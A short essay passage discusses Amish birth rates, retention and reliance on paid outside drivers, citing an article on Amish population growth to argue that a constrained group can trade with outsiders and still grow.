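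The limited evidence on births does not suggest that buying more from outsiders leads to larger families. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Those who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births, while the group as a whole showed modest signs of doing so from around age 35. Families without phones probably differ from the others in many ways, so this is only a correlation. The article also reports that retention has risen over the past hundred years. Hired drivers became available during that time, but too much else changed to tell whether they contributed.

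The Amish show that a constrained group can pay outsiders for decades and still grow as a share of the population. These sources give no figures for Amish wealth, so we can't tell how their share of wealth has changed. Writers on relative gains worry that a trading partner will use its earnings against the constrained group, but an Amish driver, such as a retired man with a van, is unlikely to do so. The population count also includes only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a community that began to drive would drop out of the total even if it kept all its members and they became richer.
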